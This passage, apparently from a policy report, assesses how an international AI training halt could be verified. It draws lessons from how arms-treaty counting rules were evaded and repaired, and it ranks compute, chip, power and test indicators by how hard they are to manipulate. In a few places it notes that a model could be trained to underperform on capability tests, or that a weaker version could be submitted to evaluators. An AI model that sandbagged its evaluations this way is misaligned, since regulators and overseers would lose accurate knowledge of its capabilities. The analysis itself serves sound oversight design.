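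Unlike satellites, whistleblowers can reveal what a site is used for. The draft agreement would cancel confidentiality contracts that stop people from reporting violations, protect their families, and offer them asylum. It does not offer money, because governments might see that as paying their citizens to defect. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would reward people who report chip smuggling, and Rahman wants a similar programme for illegal training runs.

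The studies disagree about how useful whistleblowers would be against a state. Scher and colleagues rate them very useful for international verification at every cluster size, while Rahman rates them low because a programme run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another. Scher and colleagues assume that an agreement would exist only if many people already feared AI, so more insiders would be willing to speak. Rahman's rating seems the safer assumption for a state that punishes informants, and asylum helps only those who can leave. Both agree that hidden projects are more exposed when they need more staff. A rule that forces a developer to spread its chips over many sites therefore makes whistleblowing more effective, because more sites need more staff, even if satellites can no longer find the sites.

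Intelligence agencies can follow payments, watch the black market and recruit sources abroad without new treaty powers. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China each run their own verification effort alongside the agreement's technical body, which would have to share everything it learned with both. If either country vetoed an inspection, the other could still act on its own evidence, but it could not publish that evidence without risking its sources.

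## How counting rules were evaded and repaired in arms treaties

Like the drafters of a training halt, negotiators of arms treaties had to limit something dangerous by counting something else. In the 1920s they counted the weight of warships, and in the 1970s they counted missile launchers. Governments then spent years building what those counts left out. Some of this was lawful, some rested on a disputed reading of the treaty text, and some was a breach.

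### Standard displacement

The Washington treaty of February 1922 limited total battleship tonnage to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (HM Stationery Office, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1924). No new battleship could weigh more than 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches.

A ship's weight depends on its load, so the negotiators had to pick one loading condition. They defined standard displacement as the weight of the complete ship with its crew, ammunition and stores, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board" (feed water supplies the boilers). American ships had to cross oceans and needed much more fuel than Italian ones, so counting it would have left them less weight for guns and armour. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, calls the definition a useful compromise,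 although no ship was ever in that condition.

The Japanese aircraft carrier Ryūjō came to 8,000 tonnes by the treaty definition, which left out fuel and reserve feed water, and 10,150 tonnes with a normal load, 27% more. This was lawful and no secret, because the treaty text stated the exclusion. The last naval treaty of the period, signed in London in 1936, still had the same exclusion, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

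The Washington treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. Most earlier cruisers had been smaller, with guns of about 6 inches. After the treaty, all five navies built cruisers close to both limits, much as Pakistani taxpayers crowded just below a tax notch. The next treaty, signed in London in 1930, ended this practice by limiting the total cruiser tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan.

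### Carriers too small to count

The Washington treaty allowed Japan 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers. Japan declared its two large ones, Akagi and Kaga, at 26,900 tons each, which left 27,200 tons. But the treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count toward the limit.

The Japanese navy planned Ryūjō to exploit this gap, and construction began in November 1929. To save weight, the builders gave her a light hull with no armour. The navy then doubled her required aircraft capacity to 48, so the builders added a second hangar on top of the first, which made her dangerously top-heavy. She was back in the shipyard within about a year of entering service in 1933, and a typhoon damaged her in 1935. After two rounds of modifications she weighed about 10,400 tons, enough to make her a carrier even under the old definition.

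The 1930 London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, closed the Washington treaty's displacement loophole by redefining a carrier as any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". The Japanese carrier Ryūjō was lawful when construction began, and other navies could see the problem without secret intelligence. The repair came eight years after the Washington treaty but only five months after work on the ship started, and Japan completed no others of her type.

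The same treaty created new exemptions. Warships of 600 tons or less did not count, and Japan designed a class of heavily armed torpedo boats to fit. One of them, Tomozuru, capsized in rough weather in 1934. Auxiliary ships were also exempt if they met conditions such as a design speed of at most 20 knots and no equipment for receiving aircraft. Japan built the submarine support ship Taigei in 1933–34 with a later conversion in mind, and in 1942 she became a carrier with more than 30 aircraft. Inspectors who checked Taigei against the treaty's conditions would have learned little about how quickly a shipyard could convert her.

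### The 6.1-inch line

The London treaty divided cruisers by gun size. Japan could have twelve ships with guns above 6.1 inches, totalling 108,400 tons, and it already had all twelve. It could also have 100,450 tons of cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less.

The United States had foreseen that a country might move tonnage between the two groups. A month after the signing, it asked Japan to confirm that an old cruiser could be replaced only by one in the same group, and Japan agreed. But this agreement covered replacement ships, not new guns on an existing ship.

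Each of Japan's four Mogami-class cruisers carried fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches in five turrets. Their designers allowed for a later change of turret, and in 1939–40 the navy installed ten 8-inch guns in each ship. Japan had given notice in December 1934 and was free of the naval treaties from the end of 1936, so the rearmament was lawful, even though Japan had prepared for it while the treaty was in force. Nothing in the treaty stopped a ship from moving into the heavier category once the limits lapsed.

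### Ships heavier than their declarations

The Mogami class did breach the treaty in another way. Japan declared the ships at 8,500 tons when they weighed about 11,000, which Naval Gazing describes as probably the worst violation of the tonnage limits. Other navies also declared ships below their true weight. Histories differ by a few hundred tons on the true weights.

| Ship | Declared standard tons | Actual standard tons | Excess | Status |
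|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexington (United States) | 33,000 | About 36,000 | 9% | Disputed reading |
| Gorizia (Italy) | 10,000 | About 11,700 | 17% | Breach |
| Mogami (Japan) | 8,500 | About 11,000 | 29% | Breach |
| Littorio (Italy) | 35,000 | About 40,500 | 16% | Breach |
| Bismarck (Germany) | 35,000 | About 41,000 | 17% | Breach |

Lexington began as a battlecruiser, and the Washington treaty let the United States convert her into a carrier of up to 33,000 tons. The US Navy justified exceeding that limit by 3,000 tons with a clause that allowed extra protection against air and submarine attack. But that clause was part of the rules for rebuilding existing ships, and Lexington was still under construction.

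The limit on the battleship Bismarck came from a separate agreement with Britain, which let Germany rearm to 35% of British naval strength if it kept to the Washington and London limits. According to Naval Gazing (2019), Germany had already laid down the battleship Gneisenau before the two countries signed the agreement.

The treaties required a government to report a new ship's weight, length, width and draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline), but there were no inspections. Foreign officers could estimate length and width from photographs, but draught was harder because it changes with the load. A cruiser about 640 feet long and 60 feet wide sinks roughly one foot for every 770 tons, so a government could hide 2,500 tons by understating the draught by a little over three feet.

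British designers doubted that Japan could fit fifteen guns on 8,500 tons, but they had no proof. They got better evidence about an Italian cruiser by accident in 1936, when Gorizia docked at Gibraltar for repairs and British staff could see that she was well over the limit. Britain is not known to have made a public issue of it. The Allies learned Bismarck's true weight reliably only from wartime and postwar evidence.

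All five ships in the table were within 30% of their declared weight. The European Commission accepts the same margin in estimates of training compute, so a naval treaty inspector who applied it would not have objected to any of the ships.

The London treaty of 1936 was meant to make the categories harder to blur. Its text, held by the National Library of New Zealand, barred the signatories from building capital ships (battleships and similar vessels) of less than 17,500 tons before 1943. This left a wide gap between cruisers and battleships, so a small error in a ship's weight would not change its category. The treaty also cut the maximum carrier size to 23,000 tons. But Japan, which had exploited the old categories the most, had left the conference and did not sign, so the new limits did not bind it.

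### Launchers and warheads

SALT I, the first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their long-range nuclear missiles, froze the number of launchers for five years from 1972. A launcher is a silo in the ground or a tube in a submarine. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, which mattered because the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors.

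SALT I limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. Engineers had recently developed missiles that could release several warheads towards different targets, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The United States replaced 550 land-based missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each, and 496 submarine missiles with Poseidons, which carried about ten. The number of targets these launchers could attack rose from 1,046 to about 6,600, while the number of launchers stayed the same.

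The table gives American estimates from the time. The warhead totals also include weapons on bombers, which SALT I did not cover.

| | 1972 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| American missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| American warheads | About 5,700 | About 9,200 |
| Soviet missile launchers | About 2,350 | About 2,350 |
| Soviet warheads | About 2,500 | About 5,000 |

Putting several warheads on one missile was legal under the 1972 SALT I agreement, and it surprised neither side. The United States had begun deploying Minuteman III, which carried multiple warheads, in 1970. The negotiators had discussed a ban on such missiles, but the Americans wanted on-site inspections to enforce it, and the Soviets, who had not yet tested the technology, wanted to keep the right to test it. They left the number of warheads out of the agreement, although it mattered most, because they could not agree on how to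 check it.

### Light and heavy missiles

SALT I also barred both sides from converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones, because heavy missiles can carry more warheads. The agreement did not define either term. The United States declared unilaterally that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one as heavy, but the Soviet Union never accepted this definition.

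The largest light missile at the time was the Soviet SS-11, which weighed about 50 tonnes at launch. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing many SS-11s with the SS-19, which weighed about 105 tonnes and carried up to six warheads. American intelligence tracked the SS-19's tests and saw the new silos from satellites. Members of Congress called the replacement a violation, but the US government concluded that it was not, since the Soviet Union had never agreed to the American definition of a heavy missile.

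Under the agreement, both sides accepted that a silo's dimensions could increase by no more than 10 to 15%, but this limit was ambiguous too. Making a silo 15% deeper increases its volume by 15%, but making it 15% wider increases it by 32%, because volume depends on the square of the width. If both dimensions grow by 15%, volume grows by 52%.

SALT II, signed in June 1979, repaired both definitions seven years after SALT I. It limited the increase in a silo's volume to 32% and defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or payload than the heaviest light missile either side had deployed at signing. That missile was the SS-19, which had made the repair necessary, so the treaty still counted it as a light missile.

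### Counting by type

Satellites can't show how many warheads are inside a missile, so SALT II counted missiles by type. If either side had ever flight-tested a type with multiple independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, even those with only one. A similar rule applied to launchers. The treaty capped the number of launchers for such missiles, allowing at most 820 on land, and barred both sides from putting more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than they had already tested on it.

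The rule relied on missile tests instead of on what each missile carried, which was hidden. Tests take place in the open, and the other side's radars can follow the separate warheads. The rule also left little to gain from claiming that a particular missile carried only one warhead. The Soviet Union had 180 silos near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk that looked alike from above, although some held single-warhead missiles, and it agreed to count all 180 as if they held missiles with multiple warheads.

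The counting rule overcounted Soviet weapons, so the Soviet Union used some of its allowance on weapons it did not have. SALT II never formally took effect because the US Senate did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would respect its limits, but the United States stopped doing so in 1986.

### Encrypted test signals

The type rule depended on seeing what happened during a test. A missile in flight radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel flow to its engineers, and the other side's listening stations can pick up these signals, called telemetry. If a loaded bus that weighs 2,000 kilograms releases a 200-kilogram warhead while its engine keeps the same thrust, its acceleration jumps by about 11%. From these jumps, an analyst can count the warheads and estimate the weight of each.

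From the late 1970s, Soviet engineers encrypted a growing share of the data their missiles transmitted during flight tests. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification, and each side judged when that was the case. When American officials complained, the Soviets asked which data they needed. The Americans would not say, because the answer would have revealed what their listening stations could intercept. In 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that the encryption violated a Soviet commitment, while Moscow maintained that it complied. Since the treaty did not specify which measurements had to stay readable, this is best classed as a dispute over interpretation that probably became a breach as the encryption spread to most of the data.

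The next treaty, START I, solved the problem by removing the need for judgement. Each side had to broadcast its test telemetry without encryption, with few exceptions, and give the other side recordings afterwards. The two countries signed it in 1991, twelve years after SALT II, and it took effect in 1994.

The United States and the Soviet Union resolved some disputes without a new treaty. In the 1970s the United States put shelters over some Minuteman silos during construction work, and the Soviet Union complained that they blocked its satellites' view. The two governments discussed this privately in a standing commission they had set up in 1972, and the Americans reduced and later removed the shelters.

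### Attributed warheads and inspections

START I was the first treaty between the two countries to limit the total number of warheads, nineteen years after SALT I. Each side could have 6,000, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. The treaty assigned a fixed number to each type of missile:

- 10 warheads for the Soviet SS-18
- 6 for the SS-19
- 3 for Minuteman III
- 8 for the submarine-launched Trident II.

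These attribution rules set how many warheads a missile counted as having, whereas the type rule had settled only whether it counted as having more than one. Multiplying missiles by their assigned numbers gave the total. The sides exchanged data on the location and type of their weapons, and inspectors could visit bases at short notice to check that a missile carried no more warheads than its assigned number. Inspectors also watched the gates of some missile factories continuously.

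Attribution can undercount or overcount weapons. Under START I, a B-52 bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads, though it could carry 20, and a bomber without them counted as one however many bombs it carried. Both sides had accepted this because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are therefore less useful for a surprise attack. Missiles were overcounted as the United States removed warheads from them, because the attributed total fell much more slowly than the real one. In 2009 the United States had 5,916 warheads under the treaty's rules but only about 2,000 deployed.

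### Tanks moved before the signing

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved about 57,300 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. These included about 16,400 tanks, compared with the 20,000 that each alliance could keep in Europe.

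Western governments could see much of the movement by satellite, and Soviet officials acknowledged it. The transfer was lawful because the treaty was not yet binding, although it would have been a good way to avoid destroying the weapons. The Soviet Union also claimed that three army divisions did not count because it had reassigned them to coastal defence and similar duties, but other signatories rejected this reading.

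The dispute held up ratification in Western countries, which gave Moscow a reason to settle. In June 1991, seven months after the signing, the Soviet Union agreed to count the reassigned divisions and promised to destroy or convert 14,500 pieces of the equipment east of the Urals by the end of 1995. Russia inherited the promise and missed the deadline for part of it. Even if Russia had fully met it, about three-quarters of the equipment Moscow had moved would have remained.

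### New START and its expiry

New START, which took effect in 2011, replaced most of START I's attributed warhead numbers with real counts, so a missile counted for the number of warheads it carried. According to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026), the treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Satellites could not check how many warheads a missile carried, so the treaty depended on regular reports and up to 18 inspections of individual missiles a year. NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have* (2026) reports that the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapons movements.

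For bombers, though, New START widened the gap between the number of warheads counted and the number a bomber could carry. It counted every deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead, including those that START I had counted as 10. Bombs and cruise missiles are kept in storage in peacetime, so an inspector counting the weapons on board would usually have found none, and the negotiators settled for a nominal figure.

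The Federation of American Scientists estimates, in an annual count translated in Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), that the United States has about 1,370 strategic warheads on ballistic missiles and another 300 at bomber bases. New START counted each bomber as one warhead. If the United States had 60 nuclear bombers, the number it had planned for under the treaty, the treaty total would be about 1,430 and the real total about 1,670. It would have complied with the limit of 1,550 while having 120 more warheads than that ready for use. The gap was lawful, public and agreed in advance, and no later treaty has corrected it.

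The rest of the system worked as long as inspectors could travel. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and a senior diplomat soon said that it had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). This was an obvious breach, since the other side knows when data stop arriving. Both governments still said they were keeping to the numerical limits (Fox News 2026, *No limits, no inspections*), but neither could use the treaty's procedures to check.

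New START expired on 5 February 2026. Donald Trump called it a bad deal that Russia was violating and said he wanted a modernised treaty, preferably one that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of the Arms Control Wonk podcast (Lewis and Stein, 2026), described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says* reported that the US Air Force test-fired a Minuteman III with two unarmed warheads on 3 March. The United States could add warheads to its deployed missiles without building new ones, but one test does not show that it is doing so.

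In August, six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source as saying that the two countries were not in dialogue. It also reported that Washington had not taken up Moscow's offer to keep the main limits in place.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they held talks with Vladimir Putin, and the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps towards limits. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, which may be a small opening. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has little reason to accept a cap because it has just over 600 warheads, while the other two have more than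 5,000 each.

### Which units and repairs lasted

The delays in the table run from the signing of the treaty with the gap to the signing of the agreement that addressed it.

| Gap | Status | Repair | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel left out of a ship's weight | Lawful design | None | – |
| Carriers under 10,000 tons | Lawful design | Redefinition in 1930 | 8 years |
| Ships over their declared weight | Mostly breach | None | – |
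| Several warheads per launcher | Lawful design | Type rule in 1979; limit on warheads in 1991 | 7 and 19 years |
| Undefined "heavy" missile | Disputed reading | Definition in 1979 that allowed the SS-19 | 7 years |
| Encrypted telemetry | Disputed reading, then probably breach | Ban and exchange of recordings in 1991 | 12 years |
| Equipment east of the Urals | Lawful before signing | Partial promise in 1991 | 7 months |
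| Bombers counted as one warhead | Lawful and agreed | None | – |

Lawful design weakened arms limits far more than cheating did. Governments that lied about their ships gained 16% to 29% in weight, while the United States increased the number of targets it could hit about sixfold with launchers it counted honestly. Rule-makers who worked only on catching false declarations would have missed the larger problem.

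Launchers were easy to count because silos are large, fixed and visible to satellites. The count became a poor measure of danger once each launcher could do more damage, and a fixed compute ceiling fails in the same way as algorithms improve. Warheads were a better unit, but they became usable only when governments accepted inspectors, and they stopped being verifiable when Russia turned the inspectors away. Tonnage was the worst of the three units because only a ship's owner could measure it properly.

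The repairs that worked best stopped a rule from depending on a judgement or a hidden fact. The 1930 treaty stopped using weight to define a carrier, SALT II used one observed test to decide how every missile of a type was counted, and START I required readable telemetry whether or not it mattered for verification. Clauses that depended on an undefined word, such as "heavy" or "impede", led to years of argument.

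A type rule for a halt could treat every version of a model as dangerous once any version had passed the trigger in a test. A developer would then gain nothing by submitting a weaker variant or by claiming that the released version refuses harmful requests. Radars outside the Soviet Union could track its missile tests, but a developer can test a model privately, so the rule would need mandatory tests. Missile types also took years to develop, while developers can produce new versions of a model in weeks, so the rule would have to define a type by its pre-training run, as the European Commission's definition does, and not by its product name.

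An attribution rule assigns a value when nobody can observe the real one. A halt agreement could use such a rule by lowering its ceiling to account for an assumed saving from distillation. The START I figures from 2009 show that an assigned value can become inaccurate if nobody revises it, though that error made the treaty stricter than intended. In a halt, an outdated assumption would make the limit more lenient, because algorithms improve every year.

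Most of these repairs took between seven and nineteen years because they had to wait for the next treaty. At the lowest common estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 2,000 in seven years. The European tank dispute was settled in only seven months because Western parliaments had not yet ratified the treaty and could withhold ratification, which Moscow wanted. Scher and colleagues' draft includes an emergency power to change thresholds, which would avoid this wait, at least temporarily. Most of the arms treaties had no comparable power, and their drafters could not correct a counting unit after both sides had built their forces around it.

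## Which indicators resist manipulation best, alone and combined

The indicators proposed for a training halt pose a choice between what outsiders can check and what matters most. Nuclear arms control posed a similar choice, because satellites could count missile launchers, but counting warheads required inspectors and a host government willing to admit them.

### Nine indicators side by side

In the table below, raw training compute is roughly the total that the EU counts, the upstream count adds any teacher models, and indexed compute corrects for an assumed yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The numbers are published estimates or come from the worked examples above. The last two columns are judgements about how well each indicator would hold up if a company or a state tried to defeat it. All other entries without numbers are also judgements.

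| Indicator | Undercount factor | Cost to the evader | Who would notice | Before or after the capability | Against a company | Against a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | 2.5 to 10 from distillation; up to 100 from extra inference; 9 to 36 from two years of better algorithms | Often less than nothing, since efficient training is cheaper | Cloud providers or staff if the count is false; perhaps nobody if it is honest | Before | Medium | Weak |
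| Compute counted upstream | About 1 for distillation from a declared teacher; otherwise as above | Hiding which teacher it used | The teacher's owner; inspectors who see the training data | Before | Medium to strong | Weak |
| Indexed compute | 4 after two years, if efficiency grows 6× a year and the rule assumes 3× | Keeping a method secret | The developer's engineers | Before | Medium | Weak |
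| Self-reported scores | No compute figure; one model scored 13.3% or 38.3%, depending on two settings | Almost nothing | Staff; the public after release | After | Weak | Very weak |
| Independent tests | No compute figure; one model's time horizon was 11 or 71 hours, depending on the scoring rule | Substituting a weaker version or training the model to fail | The evaluator, if it can choose the version | After | Strong with full access, otherwise weak | Weak |
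| Company size | Unlimited, since a company with no revenue can train any model | High for revenue; low for research spending | Auditors, investors, tax authorities | Unrelated | Strong, but only for deciding whom a rule covers | Does not apply |
| AI's share of research | No compute figure; Anthropic's share was 26% or over 90%, depending on the level counted | Almost nothing | Staff; auditors with the work records | Before, as a warning | Weak | Very weak |
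| Registered chips | No single figure; under 0.05% of the world's chips could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 days | $1.6 million of hardware for 10²⁴ FLOP; about $441 million for a run like Meta's largest Llama 3.1 | Chip sellers, customs offices, informants | Before | Strong at 10²⁵, medium at 10²⁴ | Medium |
| Power with satellite observation | No single figure; sites below about 10 MW look ordinary | Spreading chips over small sites | Satellite analysts, electricity companies | Before | Strong above 10 MW | Medium |

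### Ranking the indicators

Registered chips are probably the hardest indicator for a company to manipulate. Chip makers, resellers and customs offices keep the records, and a company planning a very large secret training run would have to buy hundreds of millions of dollars of hardware without alerting any of them.

Independent tests rank next, provided that the evaluator can choose which saved version of a model to test. To beat such a test, a company has to substitute a weaker model or train the model to fail, and some of its staff would know, whereas it can beat a compute count through good engineering without breaking any rule. Upstream compute comes next, then raw compute. AI's share of research and self-reported scores rank last because a company can change either with almost no effort.

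Revenue is harder to fake than anything else in the table, but a company can train a dangerous model without earning any. Indexing corrects either compute count for drift, so it doesn't need its own place in the ranking.

Whether compute counts should rank above tests depends on whether the warning must come before a dangerous model exists. Barnett argues that nobody can reliably contain such a model once it exists. If that is right, compute counts should rank higher, because a test can detect the model only after it exists.

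Against a state, satellites rank first. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that any government can use them without permission, unlike aircraft or electricity records. Registered chips rank second. Public information links 78% of the world's AI chips to an owner, but Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites holding only 15% of them. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips and may refuse to open military data centres. The other indicators rank lower because they depend on records that the state controls.

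Chips that counted their own operations could change this ranking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Nvidia's H100 already has suitable counters, but they were designed for debugging and owners can access them through the chip's firmware. A version fit for enforcement would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, which means between 2032 and 2034 even if work began now. The paper argues that the counters would not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors could tell that someone had tampered with them.

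The table's ratings also assume that regulators have independent records. The same paper finds that the EU, the UK and the rescinded US order all relied on developers' self-reported figures.

### The published comparisons

Heim and Koessler made the broadest published comparison, rating eleven metrics on seven features. They call it a first pass. These are some of their ratings:

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Outsiders can verify |
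|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | High |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | High |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

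Training compute scores best on every criterion except correlation with risk. The number of users also scores well, but nobody knows it until after release, and it is little help in judging a model that its developer keeps in-house or that someone steals.

They rate the difficulty of circumventing a compute threshold as "high", which looks too generous for a threshold meant to trigger a halt. They reason that, with a given design and training algorithm, a developer can't use less compute without getting a less capable model. They don't count better algorithms as circumvention, but a developer could use them to train an equally dangerous model with less compute.

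Their own figures also point to a large undercount. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, yet they recommend counting only pre-training. To compensate, they suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower. That would cover gains of up to 10 times, but not the 10 to 20 times at the upper end of their range. They also wrote in 2024, before reasoning models were common, and did not expect later training to let a model skip several generations.

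In the study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues compare compute with two alternatives, one of which is the cost of training. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations corresponds to roughly $7 million, but computing gets about 1.35 times cheaper every year, so the same sum would buy 1.8 times as many operations after two years. Regulators would also have to decide whether salaries and failed experiments count. The researchers conclude that a cost threshold is feasible but has little advantage over one based on compute.

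The other alternative is a benchmark score, which measures capability directly. Erben, Negele and colleagues warn that a developer can train a model to underperform, and that the model a regulator tests may differ from the one people use. They suggest combining many benchmarks into a single score. This makes it harder to lower the result by preparing for one test. However, a developer can still lower all the scores at once by submitting a weaker version of its model.

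These comparisons show a trade-off between how hard an indicator is to fake and how closely it tracks capability. An indicator is hard to fake when somebody other than the developer keeps the record. Chip sellers, electricity companies and tax authorities record machines, power and money, but these are inputs to training. Capability is a property of the finished model, which the developer holds, so the developer usually controls the indicators closest to it. An independent test partly avoids this trade-off, but only to the extent that the developer gives up control of the model to the evaluator.

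### Whether compute can serve as a filter

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research arm, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In its summary of her argument for policymakers, Cohere said training compute lacks a clear, well-evidenced link to harm, unlike the measures behind doctors' threshold for low birth weight and airports' thresholds for the risk of aircraft hitting obstacles.

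Cohere gives several reasons why a compute threshold could direct scrutiny at harmless large models while more capable small ones escape it. Removing duplicates from training data can improve a model without any extra compute. Researchers have deleted a large share of some networks' parameters without affecting performance, and on some tasks more training compute has made models worse. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. Risk also depends on the training data, how people use the model, and the safety work done on it.

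*The LLM Mirage* (2026) applies a similar argument to military uses of AI, where it expects a single compute threshold to miss harmful systems and catch large ones unrelated to weapons. It considers a proxy especially brittle when regulators treat it as the thing they are governing rather than a partial sign of it.

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk", but reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. A threshold only has to select models for closer examination, and other laws use simple numbers this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration before starting a full ecological risk assessment. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks, although some of them may turn out to be harmless.

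Erben, Negele and colleagues answer Hooker point by point:

- Small models may outperform large ones, but the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.
- The current numbers lack a clear scientific basis, so regulators should set them to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models.
- The rules leave technical details of counting unclear, which standard estimation methods can fix.
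- Better data and training techniques raise capability without more compute, so regulators should adjust the threshold for them.
- Fixed thresholds become outdated, so experts should review them continuously.

Lennart Heim co-wrote both replies, so they are not independent endorsements of the filter.

The replies work well for a reporting rule. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to do some paperwork, and the EU lets the developer argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The replies work less well for a halt. The Commission's power to designate smaller models would come too late, because officials would need a trained model to judge its capabilities. Hooker's point about small but capable models is therefore a stronger objection to a halt triggered by compute than to the laws she was criticising. Pistillo and Villalobos, who want to keep compute thresholds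 and close their loopholes, say lawmakers rely on these thresholds mainly because they are easy to use. That is a good reason to use compute to choose which models to examine, but it doesn't show that every dangerous model will be examined.

### Combining two indicators

Suppose each of two indicators misses 30% of dangerous training runs and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. These rates are invented because nobody has measured the real ones for most indicators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, for example, found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

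If the two indicators fail independently and a halt follows when either one raises an alarm, a dangerous run escapes only if both miss it:

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

A harmless run avoids a halt only if neither indicator raises an alarm, so the rate of false alarms is

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

A rule can also require both alarms, or any two out of three.

| Rule | Dangerous runs missed | Harmless runs that raise an alarm |
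|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 30% | 5% |
| Either of two | 9% | 9.75% |
| Both of two | 51% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Either of two, when one act of concealment defeats both | 30% | 9.75% |

In the last row, the same runs escape both indicators, so the second indicator catches nothing new but nearly doubles the false alarm rate.

Real cases would probably fall in between. If one act of concealment hides 10% of dangerous runs from both indicators, and their remaining failures are independent, the either-one rule misses about 14% of dangerous runs. Adding indicators that the same act defeats can never bring this below 10%. It therefore matters more that a second indicator takes a separate trick to defeat than that it is accurate on its own.

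Power records and satellite images are a poor pair by this standard. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining independent methods, but their analysis shows that these two weaken together. Both identify a data centre by the heat and electricity use of a large site, so an owner who spreads the chips over small sites defeats both. Self-reported compute and self-reported scores are an even worse pair, because a company can lower both by leaving one model out of its declarations.

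A chip registry and independent tests probably resist manipulation best as a pair. The registry would not reveal a strong model distilled with little compute, but tests could still show what the model can do. A developer that hides a model from evaluators still needs chips, which the registry could record. Both indicators fail when someone trains a secret model on smuggled chips, or when a state trains one on chips from its own factories. Whistleblowers would be a useful third source because they could still report the model in either case.

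Some rules require two conditions at once. The rescinded US order covered large computing clusters only if they exceeded both 10²⁰ operations a second and 100 gigabits a second of network capacity. An owner could avoid coverage by staying below either threshold, and newer training methods need much less network capacity.

The filter that Heim and Koessler recommend would have the same weakness if a halt required a model to cross the compute threshold and then fail a capability test. With the invented rates, it would miss 51% of dangerous runs. A regulator can avoid most of these extra misses by setting the compute threshold low. Suppose a lower threshold misses only 5% of dangerous runs but catches 40% of harmless ones. After the capability test, the rule would miss 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 = 33.5% of dangerous runs, close to the test's own 30%, and would halt only 2% of harmless ones. The regulator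 would have to test 40% of all harmless runs. Raising the threshold to save on assessments, as Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend for the EU, would make a halt filter miss more dangerous runs.

### Anti-circumvention clauses

A general anti-circumvention clause lets a regulator act against a developer that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. For example, the clause might treat a run as over the trigger if the developer arranged its training mainly to stay under it. Many countries' tax laws have similar clauses.

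Erben, Negele and colleagues describe the problem such a clause would address, though they do not propose one. Every definition of training compute gives developers an incentive to design models that meet the definition but defeat its purpose. They note that new techniques can appear in less than a year and consider it impractical to write a specific rule for each one.

A developer's purpose is hard to prove. Distillation, reinforcement learning and more efficient algorithms all lower the compute count, but they also save money or produce better models, so a developer can always give a business reason for using them. A clause based on purpose would catch a developer that split a run among three shell companies, because that arrangement has no other use, but it would miss most of the lawful routes, which undercount compute by the largest factors.

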